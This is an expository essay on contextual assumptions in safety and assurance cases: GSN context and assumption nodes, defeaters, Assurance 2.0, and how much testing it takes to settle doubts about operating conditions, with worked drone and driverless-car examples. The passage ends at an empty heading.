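# Contextual assumptions in safety cases and the cost of settling doubts about them

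## Safety cases, their assumptions and the doubts raised against them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices often ask for one before allowing a system into service. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers arguments about security and other properties. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) quotes the definition in a British defence standard, which requires a compelling case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case can therefore show at most that a system is safe if the environment where people use it is like the one the argument describes. A contextual assumption is anything the case takes as true about that environment, the users or the operating conditions.

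Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides assurance into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, and, given those assumptions, the specification satisfies the requirements and the implementation satisfies the specification. Checking the last two claims means comparing one document with another, which a machine can partly do for software, but the assumptions must be checked against the world. If they are false, the system can be unsafe even when the work on specification and implementation is flawless. Rushby notes that DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, covers only specification and implementation. He reports that by 2017 investigators had traced no aircraft accident to a flaw in software development, though flawed requirements had played a part in some.

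### A small example

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describe a case they are building for a system that grants or refuses flight permission to small drones. The system looks at the mission, the environmental conditions and the operator's qualifications. The main claim is that the drone "can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions". A much reduced version, put together from the wind and battery examples they publish, might look like this:

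- Top claim: the drone can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions.
  - Claim: the drone can fly safely in the wind it will meet.
    - Evidence: the flight tests that set its maximum wind speed, the forecast, and current wind readings.
    - Side-claim: the winds in the tests were like the winds on the route.
  - Claim: the battery will last for the whole mission.
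    - Evidence: the reading from the battery monitor.

A claim is a statement that is true or false. An argument step supports a claim with either evidence or lower claims, and Rushby treats the two kinds of step differently. When the support is evidence, people weigh it and accept the claim as settled once the evidence passes some threshold. A step from lower claims should ultimately be a matter of logic, meaning that the higher claim must be true if all the lower ones are.

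Wind tests describe past flights, so they are evidence about tomorrow's flight only if tomorrow's wind is like the wind in the tests. The side-claim states that condition explicitly so that a reviewer can challenge it. The battery branch also needs a side-claim, such as that the reading still holds in the cold, but many authors would leave it out. Real cases are far larger than this one. Rushby remarks that testing alone can require dozens of items of supporting evidence.

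### Where context enters

Contextual assumptions are plainest in the wording of the top claim. The drone's claim applies only "in the specified environmental conditions", so its scope depends on what those conditions are. For road vehicles, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Specifying them more tightly makes the claim easier to support but less useful. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has a mock example in which the argument shows that the system is safe on Tuesdays, which is too narrow a conclusion to justify approval.

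Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing arguments as diagrams. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains it. Claims, called "goals", go in rectangles, and references to evidence go in circles. Parallelograms can hold explanations of the step from one level to the next. A context node holds a short statement or a reference to a document, specifying how to interpret the claim beside it. In the working group's running example, the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate in a certain plant has three context nodes, for the design of the press, its operation and the plant. An assumption node, an oval with the letter A, holds "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", which can be about the system, its operating context, its users or its environment.

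Both kinds of node apply to the whole argument below them, so an author needs to attach an assumption only once. This keeps diagrams readable, but it also means that everything below can depend on a single assumption near the top, such as "gusts on the route are no stronger than forecast" in the drone's case.

The other widely used notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has no context symbol, as Graydon points out. Its users can write the conditions into the claims themselves, or into side-claims like the one about the wind tests. Rushby's nearest equivalent is the "warrant", an explanation of why the cited claims and evidence suffice for a given step. The choice of notation affects what readers expect. They expect to find support beneath a side-claim, because it is still a claim, but not beneath an assumption node in GSN.

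### Defining a context and asserting that it holds

Suppose the drone's case has a context node that reads "wind conditions" and points to a document. The node's author may be defining "specified conditions" as winds up to 18 metres per second, a limit that appears in one of the Iowa State team's examples. Nobody can refute a definition. But the author may instead be asserting that the wind on this route will stay below 18 metres per second, which could turn out to be false within hours.

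Graydon found that the authoritative accounts of GSN rule out reading a context node as an assertion, because they forbid using one for information meant to support a claim. They leave it unclear whether the node defines a term or just points to background material. Yet Hawkins and colleagues used context nodes as assertions in a 2011 proposal for clearer safety arguments, so two readers of one diagram may interpret it differently. Graydon imagines several people sharing the review of a large case. One reads a node about the operating context as a statement of scope and sees nothing to check. Another finds a statement in the attached document about what the operating context is, and assumes that the review has already confirmed it, although nobody has. Graydon ties no accident to this hypothetical, but it is easy to believe because each reviewer behaves sensibly on his or her own reading.

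He proposes using context nodes only for definitions. The argument should read as if the full definition replaced the short phrase everywhere, and anything that could be true or false should go elsewhere in the argument, normally as a supported claim. In his reworking of a published argument about an insulin pump, "routine use" becomes a definition that refers to the user's guide and the treatment guidelines, while the completeness of the list of hazards becomes a claim that needs evidence. Text prepared for version 2.4 of the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* specification adopts his definition. The 2021 GSN standard still allows a context node to hold either a reference or a statement.

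Hawkins and colleagues wrote the original pump argument. They treated context as something that had to be true, so they wrote separate arguments for confidence in it. One doubt they considered was that patients might tamper with the pump. They answered that these patients are generally responsible, that there were no reports of tampering, and that checks inside the pump would very probably reveal it. The internal checks are a decent reason, but the lack of reports is a weak one unless somebody was looking for tampering. Gohar and colleagues list "arguing from ignorance" among the fallacies they found in safety arguments. Hawkins and colleagues did, however, record the assumption as something that could be wrong.

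### Defeaters

A specific doubt of this kind is called a defeater. If true, it undermines a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Gohar and colleagues phrase theirs as clauses beginning with "unless". The idea comes from epistemology. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and later writers added undermining defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes the three by what they attack. The published drone examples are not sorted this way, but sorting them is not hard.

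A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes against the claim that a drone can safely fly in the current wind.

An undermining defeater is a doubt about the evidence for a claim. For example, the claim that the battery will last relies on a reading from the battery monitor, and that reading is weak evidence if nobody has calibrated the monitor.

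An undercutting defeater is a doubt about whether the evidence supports the claim. The flight tests that set the drone's maximum wind speed may be accurate but have included no turbulent wind, in which case they don't support any conclusion about a turbulent day. In the small case above, this doubt directly challenges the side-claim.

People often mix up the types of defeater. The SCSC working group cautions that it is all too easy to challenge sound evidence when the problem is how the author uses it. Specialists also disagree on the terms. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, while *Assurance 2.0* (2020) applies "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for the confidence required. Rushby does not find the scheme very helpful, and he has a point for doubts about the environment, where whether the doubt is true matters more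 than its label. In the drone's case, turbulence above the rooftops both rebuts the claim about wind and undercuts the tests, and which label fits depends mostly on where the author wrote the assumption down.

GSN had no way to show doubts in a diagram until version 3 of its standard, in 2021. A dashed arrow now runs from a challenge to the element it disputes, which can be a context node or an assumption as well as a claim, and a cross marks any element the challenge defeats. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides by the standard's working group, links the addition to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases, which came from his review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

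Once someone raises a defeater, it has to be investigated. The investigation sustains the defeater if it confirms the doubt, and refutes it if it shows the doubt to be false. Suppose a team sends up instruments along the drone's route. If the measurements are good enough to rule out dangerous shear at the planned height, they refute the defeater, and the team can add them to the case as evidence. If the instruments find such shear, they sustain the defeater, and the team has to revise the case, perhaps by changing the drone, keeping it below a certain height, or claiming less.

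A residual doubt is one that remains after investigation and that people openly accept as tolerable. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim has no support until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. Rushby would keep the record of challenges and replies in the case for later reviewers.

### Which doubts count as contextual

Gohar and colleagues built the 2025 taxonomy to find out what kinds of defeater occur in practice. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained publicly available safety arguments, then followed citations to and from the key ones. They dropped the many papers that had part of a safety case but no defeaters. With their own drone arguments added, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the team coded the defeaters independently and then settled their differences. The taxonomy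 has seven categories: logical fallacies, contextual defeaters, and defeaters concerning requirements, structure, adversaries, uncertainty and the validity of evidence.

The taxonomy is based on only six arguments, which the paper attributes to how few safety cases are public. The paper also acknowledges that the categories overlap, and the authors had tried the taxonomy on only one new case, their own. It is a reasonable guide to the kinds of doubt that occur, but it cannot show how common each kind is.

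Their broad contextual category covers any challenge that arises when a system's "predefined standards or assumptions do not hold in its operating environment", including faults, human errors, wrong configuration, monitoring failures and environmental factors. In the examples for the drone's battery, the battery comes loose in flight, the pilot miscalculates the length of the mission, someone misconfigures the battery monitor, interference stops the battery level from reaching the ground station, or a stronger wind than anticipated drains the charge. The wind and, arguably, the interference are part of the drone's surroundings, but a loose battery is a fault in the drone itself.

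The taxonomy places several doubts about the surroundings under other headings. Problems of evidence include training data that lacked the wind patterns around tall buildings, winds that change over the years, and tests without turbulence. Deliberate jamming of the radio link counts as adversarial.

The same thing happens in the group's *Defeater Cards*, which proposes a standard form for recording a defeater, with a field for the operational context in which it applies. One worked example is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and avoids other aircraft by combining radar, cameras and the positions that aircraft broadcast. The safety argument relied on the sensors backing each other up, which assumed that sensor noise behaves the same way in every environment. With glare near the horizon or partial cloud, the sensors disagreed, and the system alternated between "avoid" and "ignore".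 According to the card, this happened in 15% of 100 test missions and was discovered in operational testing, after the certification prototype. The card labels the defeater "evidence validity", although "contextual" would have fitted equally well.

From here on, "contextual defeater" has a narrower sense than in the taxonomy and means a doubt about an assumption on the environment or the conditions of use. The glare counts, whatever its label, as would a doubt about whether the pilots will have the training that the case assumes, but the loose battery and the pilot's arithmetic error do not. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, but the central cases are doubts that nobody can settle by studying the drone alone.

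Even the small case above rests on many assumptions about wind, temperature, radio interference and pilots, and its writers could record any of them in an oval marked A without examining it further. How thoroughly must someone examine such an assumption before anyone relies on it?

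## Why a doubt about operating conditions can take so much work to settle

In its advice on which defeaters to investigate first, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that those aimed at contextual assumptions "may require major work to assess". It gives no measurements to support this, and its only figures for effort are scores between 0 and 1 that a safety team assigns by judgement. It also lists some general reasons why an investigation can be laborious, such as missing evidence, scarce experts and tests that nobody has developed yet, but those apply just as well to doubts about software. Doubts about operating conditions take work to settle for other reasons too, and simple arithmetic shows how much work some of these add.

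### Gathering evidence in the field

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that checking aircraft software against its specification is slow and expensive, but that the industry knows how to do it. The description of an autopilot's environment is harder to check because it covers aerodynamics, weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems the autopilot deals with. A team that sends up instruments to look for turbulence on the drone's route needs readings from every kind of weather the safety case covers, and may have to wait months for some of it.

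Analysts must then interpret the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. To count the monitor's mistakes, an analyst must establish what it should have done each time. If it allowed the manoeuvre, the analyst can often look at what happened next. But if it braked and nobody got hurt, the analyst still doesn't know whether braking was necessary, because braking changed the outcome. The analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and the result depends on the model used.

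Analysts also need to know the conditions at the time. Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of warning systems in connected vehicles. The trial recorded video, and logged vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts later went through the recordings and noted the road geometry, the manoeuvre, the lighting and the weather.

Less detailed records save work but can mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. They found that an assessor who makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their mathematics does not cover logs that omit the weather, but such logs have a similar gap, because nobody can tell from them whether the failures happened in fog.

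### A list of conditions with no clear end

Someone has to think of turbulence before anyone can measure it on the route. The drone's environment also includes rain, ice, dust, birds, kites, cranes and radio interference, and conditions that are harmless alone can do harm together. In the Iowa State team's example, the sensors were confused by a combination of low sun and partial cloud, which are both common. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Most of these will not matter, but the drone's team needs a reason to set them aside.

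*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives an example in which the overlooked condition is a date. Suppose that a program mishandles 29 February and has no other defect. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run without fault for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. More testing of the same kind during those four years would not have revealed the defect, but a single test would have been enough once someone thought of leap years.

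Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should not treat software failures as random, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, whom they criticise, accept that failures recur in this way but reply that it is still uncertain when the circumstances will recur. Neither view seems to make a doubt about the environment easier to settle, because the team still needs to know which circumstances matter and how often they arise.

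Engineers sometimes settle on a fixed list of conditions that a system must handle. In the nuclear industry, this list is called the "design basis" and consists of the worst-case environmental challenges. Reviewers then have a finite list to check, although they can still doubt whether it contains the right challenges. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the deployment environment is typically unknown for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other companies build into their products. In that case, the model's developer can't write the list, and each company that builds an application has to write its own.

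### How much exposure a rare condition needs

Even when everyone agrees on the condition to study, it may not occur often enough to test. Suppose a driverless car's safety case includes the assumption that the car copes with fog, and a reviewer doubts it. The developer wants to show that the probability of failure on a foggy trip is below some value p. If the probability were exactly p, and trips were independent, the chance of n foggy trips in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. The developer chooses n so that this chance is at most a small α, such as 0.05. If the car then completes n foggy trips without failing, the developer can claim with confidence 1 − α (95% when α is 0.05) that the probability is below p.

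For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the number of trips needed is

n = ln(1/α) / p.

At 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3/p trips without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. To show that the car fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 foggy trips, that means about 30,000 foggy trips without a failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* has a table with the same figure, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. If 1% of ordinary trips are foggy, the car will have to make about 3 million ordinary trips to get 30,000 foggy ones.

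| Failure probability to rule out on a foggy trip | Foggy trips without failure (95% confidence) | Ordinary trips, if 1% are foggy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

How much of this work is necessary depends on the claim. The developer may claim only that the average trip has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. If 1% of trips are foggy, fog alone would bring the average to that limit only if it caused failures on 1 foggy trip in 100. Ruling that out takes 300 foggy trips, which the car will make within about 30,000 trips overall. The 3 million trips are needed for a claim about fog itself. The weaker claim is legitimate, but it allows a much higher risk for people who travel in fog, and it holds only while fog stays at about 1% of trips.

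These numbers also assume that the test produces no failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a developer fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again from zero. With one failure in the record, the same 95% claim takes about 47,000 foggy trips instead of 30,000.

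The best-known calculation of this kind is in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require enough driving for about 96 deaths to occur. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

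Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates if the cars performed perfectly. For deaths, the figure is 275 million miles. These figures are for driving as a whole, and demonstrating an acceptable death rate in a condition present on 1% of miles would take 27.5 billion ordinary miles. A large commercial fleet can cover 275 million miles, but it does so in service, after the decision that the safety case was supposed to inform.

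Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers should expect to wait more than a million years for one failure if they test a single copy, or 114 years if they test 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant probability of failure for each input. They note that if the probability varies during the flight, testing takes even longer, because testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

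Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same level in 16 days. This does not help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but some protection systems act very rarely. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, testers put the computer-based system that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated demands, instead of waiting for real emergencies, to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000. The result depends on how closely the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, so a doubt about the resemblance is another doubt about the environment.

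### What newer methods save

Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the exposure needed. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road and then correct the result for the difference. To make the correction, they need to know how often each situation occurs. Salako and Muhammad observe that such methods typically need a validated simulation, detailed data or a full statement of the assessor's prior beliefs. For the doubt about fog, someone must already have measured how fog affects the sensors and how common it is. Once those measurements exist, the reduction in exposure can be large.

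Another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, combines test results with what the assessor already has grounds to believe, and takes the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with both. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, explains a result of this kind by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. The probability that software survives n future demands is the probability that it has no faults plus the probability that it has faults but does not fail on any of those demands. The first probability does not depend on n. If the assessor is at least 90% confident that there are no faults, a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the future operation is enough to put the probability of surviving that operation well above 90%.

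By comparison, the classical formula requires a record three times as long as the future operation even to show, at 95% confidence, that the expected number of failures during that operation is below one. For an aircraft type that will make between 100 million and a billion flights, a record one tenth as long is still 10 to 100 million flights, but airlines build it up gradually in service.

The saving comes almost entirely from the 90% confidence, which in Rushby's account comes from careful work to establish that the software meets its requirements. A doubt about the environment is a doubt about whether those requirements suit the actual operating conditions, so the developer can't use the same confidence to answer it. Rushby says the analysis extends to whole systems with suitable adjustments, but then the assessor's confidence would already have to cover the environment.

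A conservative Bayesian calculation does not always require less testing. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the required number of failure-free demands is 46,861, 49,322 or 51,882, depending on the assessor's assumptions. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies the approach to driverless vehicles, counting each trip as one demand, so that early safe trips can support a limited number of further trips.

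### When the mix of conditions changes

Test results can also lose their value without any change to the system. Suppose that a driverless car fails on 1 in 100,000 trips in clear weather (0.00001) and on 1 in 1,000 in fog (0.001). If 5% of trips are foggy, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000595.

The operator then expands to a coastal city where 20% of trips are foggy:

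0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.000208.

The failure rate is 3.5 times higher, though the car is no worse than before in either kind of weather. A claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips would be true in the first city and false in the second. The claim becomes false once more than about 9% of trips are in fog. An operator who knew only the overall rate from the first city could not predict this.

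The operational profile is the share of actual use that falls under each condition. Daniels and Tudor insist that a statistical claim about software is valid only if the test profile is identical to the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show that evidence from a different profile still has some value, and calculate how much.

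They divide demands into classes, such as clear and foggy trips. If N tests produce no failures and the test profile matches the operational one, the upper limit on the failure probability is ln(1/α)/N, which is the earlier formula turned round. If the profiles differ, a safe upper limit is

(largest value of pᵢ/tᵢ) × ln(1/α)/N,

where pᵢ is the share of class i in operation and tᵢ its share in the tests. With 5% fog in the tests and 20% in operation, the largest ratio is 4. A run of 30,000 trips without failure, which supported a limit of 1 in 10,000 in the first city, supports only 4 in 10,000 in the second, as if the developer had made just 7,500 trips. The limit rises by a little more than the 3.5 in the example because it allows for the possibility that every failure happens in fog.

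Rare classes can make the loss much worse because testing provides very little evidence about them. Bishop and Povyakalo work through a test of 3,000 demands in five classes, of which the rarest has only 6 tests, or 0.2%. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the rare class grows by 10 percentage points in operation, it makes up about a tenth of all demands, and their simple formula multiplies the limit by 51, while an exact calculation multiplies it by 40.

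The remedy takes surprisingly little work in this example. If the testers run 300 extra tests on the rare class, a shift of 10 points towards any class can raise the limit by a factor of at most 2.3. If they run 300 extra tests on all five classes, which increases the total number of tests by half, the original limit still holds after any shift of up to 10 points. Bishop and Povyakalo expect the extra testing to be fairly modest in practice. That is believable for reactor protection, because engineers there have a list of the incidents to which the system must respond and can simulate each one on demand.

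Testing takes more work when nobody knows the mix. Suppose there are 50 classes of trip, any of which might account for up to 20% of trips, and the probability of failure must be no more than 1 in 10,000. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, each class then needs about 6,000 tests. That makes about 300,000 in total, ten times as many as for a known mix.

A class of conditions missing from the list is an even bigger problem. If 1% of trips take place in a condition that nobody tested, the system could fail on every one of those trips without contradicting the test results. More tests in other conditions therefore can't bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1 in 100 trips.

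### When one assumption supports many claims

If a doubt turns out to be true, developers may also have to redo work that depended on the assumption. Suppose the drone's developers assumed near the top of their argument that gusts on the route would be no stronger than forecast, and measurements show that they are stronger. The developers may have used that assumption to set the maximum wind speed, estimate how long the battery lasts, and decide how far the drone must stay from buildings. They now have to trace each use, decide which results still hold, and redo the rest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends investigating doubts with such wide consequences early, because the resulting changes can invalidate analysis the team has already done.

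Some evidence, mostly from changes to software, shows how much work it takes to trace consequences. Safety standards require engineers to do a "change impact analysis", which means working out what else a proposed change affects. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 people in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems, and estimated that engineers there spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this analysis.

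The time taken by individual analyses varied widely. Some interviewees put the average at less than an hour and others at one or two days. Several said their longest analysis took a day or two, while one junior developer said "several months of calendar time". The interviews also suggest that engineers had less trouble tracing the effects of a change through the source code than through the requirements, specifications and tests.

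Those hours cover the analysis of what a change affects but leave out most of the work that follows. One senior engineer estimated that this analysis takes about a tenth of the time needed to resolve an issue. The estimates are rough because the interviewees found it hard to separate the analysis from the rest of their work. All the interviewees came from one company.

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016), a larger study from the same year, drew on 97 practitioners in 16 fields of application. They most often did this analysis entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was about inadequate tools. De la Vara and colleagues note that a safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other documents, any of which may change. They list specifications of assumptions and operating conditions among the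 kinds of evidence to reassess, but found practically no earlier information about the tools that companies use for them. The survey covered circumstances, tools and difficulties, and was not designed to measure the hours spent.

Few measurements of reassessment exist, and neither study measured how much work it takes to settle a doubt about the environment. The claim that such doubts can take major work therefore rests on reasoning like that above and on practitioners' experience. This is decent support for the claim that some doubts take a great deal of work to settle, but it gives a team little help in estimating how much the next one will take.

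### Conditions that other people control

A developer can freeze the software during testing, but not the drone's surroundings. A new tower may change the wind along the route, and another company's transmitter may interfere with the radio link. The owners have no duty to tell the drone's operator, who may need their permission even to take measurements. A survey that refuted a doubt about turbulence last year is no longer good evidence if the tower went up this spring.

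Running many copies of a system at once does not fully solve the problem. A hundred drones flying for a month log about as many hours as one drone flying for eight years, but they experience only one month's weather. Daniels and Tudor make the general point with a million copies of a program that run for an hour each. The total running time is the same as for one copy that runs for a million hours, but there is no reason to expect the environment to behave in one hour as it does over a million. The formula for n only counts trials, so whoever applies it has to check that the trials are independent and drawn from the right conditions, which would rule out thirty thousand trips through the same week of fog.

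Users are part of the environment too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people adapt to a system and use it in ways its designers did not intend, and that guidance on human factors tends to concentrate on trained operators even though the public now uses many systems. Evidence about behaviour can be hard to get even for a small group. One of the sample doubts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* is that managers under pressure to keep an AI system online might not follow the procedure for shutting it down. A company can hold a drill, but the participants will know that no revenue is at stake. The paper proposes that, if the doubt proves justified, an independent authority should oversee the decision, which may well be easier than predicting what the managers would do.

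### Doubts that are cheap to settle

Many contextual doubts are easier to settle, because somebody has already recorded the answer or because engineers can create the condition whenever they like. If a reviewer asks whether the drone might take off in winds above its limit of 18 metres per second, an engineer can look up the published limit and check that someone has entered it correctly in the system that grants flight permission. A map will show whether the route passes near an airport. A doubt about the battery in cold weather takes longer to settle, but the team can test the battery in a cold chamber instead of waiting for winter. One investigation may also settle several doubts, as when the same instruments measure both wind and temperature along the route.

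Rushby considers the objection that checking every potential defeater would take too much work, since many will turn out to be harmless. He believes that in a really sound case people can dismiss most of them quickly, for reasons the case's authors have already considered and written down. This is plausible for a nearly finished case, but he offers no data for it, and someone had to do the work behind those reasons. For example, people might quickly dismiss a doubt about fog by citing a record of 30,000 foggy trips, but those trips took a long time to complete.

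Confirming a doubt can also take much less work than refuting it. If the driverless car fails on 1 foggy trip in 100, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 300 foggy trips, and may well see one in the first 50. The developer needs the tens of thousands of trips only when the car keeps succeeding and the developer wants to rule out an even rarer failure.

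## The view that every doubt must be resolved or openly accepted before deployment

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, argue that examination should continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy. They call the resulting confidence "indefeasible", and their method for reaching it is Assurance 2.0. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they add that a team must identify the doubts but may leave some unresolved if it is confident they will not change the decision. On this view, a team can't leave a doubt about fog off the record just because settling it would take 30,000 trips. The team must settle it, or somebody must assess the risk and openly accept it.

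### Reasons for such a strict standard

The criterion comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby illustrates it with Alice, who trusts a clock without considering that it might be faulty. In the traditional version of the story, the clock has stopped but happens to show the right time, so Alice is right only by luck. A drone team that assumes light winds without checking, and then gets them, is also right only by luck. Rushby thinks Alice should have sought evidence about the clock. He credits Barker with the line "what you don't know can't hurt you", meaning that someone with an indefeasible belief is safe from such surprises.

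Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that any weaker standard leaves gaps in the argument, and that a gap may hide a safety flaw. One of their examples is the choice of where to armour American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The counts were accurate, but the case for armouring the fuselage assumed, without saying so, that the surviving planes represented all planes. Under Assurance 2.0, an author has to write down the missing step between "most damaged" and "most in need of armour", where a reviewer can challenge it.

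The standard also affects how much testing is needed. Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of tests, but the reduction depends on prior confidence that the system has no faults, and a safety case with unexamined doubts is a poor basis for that confidence.

### How an open doubt affects the rest of the case

A reviewer raises a defeater in Assurance 2.0 by attaching a node to whatever part of the diagram looks suspect. The reviewer may write only that something seems wrong. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give rules for working out whether each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim with an uninvestigated defeater is unsupported, however good the evidence beneath it. A claim further up is true only if everything it rests on is true, including the side-claim, and is otherwise unsupported.

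In the drone's case, suppose a reviewer attaches "the tests included no turbulent wind" to the side-claim that the winds in the tests were like those on the route. The side-claim becomes unsupported, and so do the claim that the drone can fly safely in the wind it will meet and, in turn, the top claim. The battery branch is unaffected, but the top claim needs both branches.

Confirming the doubt would leave the side-claim unsupported, not false, because the route may still have no turbulence. Similarly, a false claim lower down doesn't make the top claim false. If tolerable wind and a good battery together guarantee a safe mission, a poor battery doesn't necessarily make the mission unsafe, since the mission may be short. Assuming that it does is the fallacy of "denying the antecedent". An "exact" defeater, however, states the opposite of a claim, so confirming it does make the claim false.

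Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an argument that a newly installed electric light is OK because its bulb, switch and wiring are OK, with a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. The defeater is the doubt that any of the three may be OK now but fail soon. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the doubt about the bulb, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring. The defeater is therefore unsettled and the top claim is unsupported, even though the light works today. The revised case would specify how long the light should last and under what pattern of use, which are contextual matters that the first version left out.

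This rule gives reviewers a lot of power, because they can make the top claim unsupported by stating a doubt in one sentence, without evidence. The rule is easier to accept because "unsupported" means only that a question is open.

### Three ways to close a doubt

Suppose the drone's case assumes that nothing along the route will block the radio link to the ground station, and a reviewer points out that a nearby port has powerful radar. The team measures the signal along the route on several working days and finds that the link holds. It adds the results to the case as a small argument beneath the defeater. If that argument is sound, it refutes the defeater, and the claims above regain their earlier values.

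If instead the link fails for several seconds near the port, the measurements sustain the defeater. The team has to change the argument and perhaps the drone, for example by making it turn back whenever it loses the link. It can then mark the defeater as "addressed", which turns it into a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a comment may puzzle later readers, because the argument it was raised against no longer exists. They suggest the team could instead rewrite it as a refuted defeater against the new argument.

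The fix needs scrutiny too. Chen's NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (2025) describes an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If they share an operating system, one bug can disable all three. Using different software on each computer reduces that danger, but each new program interacts with the rest of the aircraft in its own way, which creates new ways to fail. Similarly, a drone that turns back automatically might turn into the path of another aircraft.

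The team can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt. It might do so because the link fails for only a few hundredths of a second, or because it cannot rule out interference from a visiting ship. The defeater then counts as false in the rest of the case, just as if the team had refuted it. Because acceptance restores support so easily, Bloomfield and Rushby require the team to show that the likelihood of having wrongly accepted the doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below some threshold for concern.

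Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, require a finished case to have no unrefuted defeaters except those identified as residual risks. An investigation may end without an answer, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that the affected claim then stays unsupported. This could easily happen with doubts about the environment, because the money may run out before the weather needed to investigate them occurs.

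### Assumptions count as true until somebody objects

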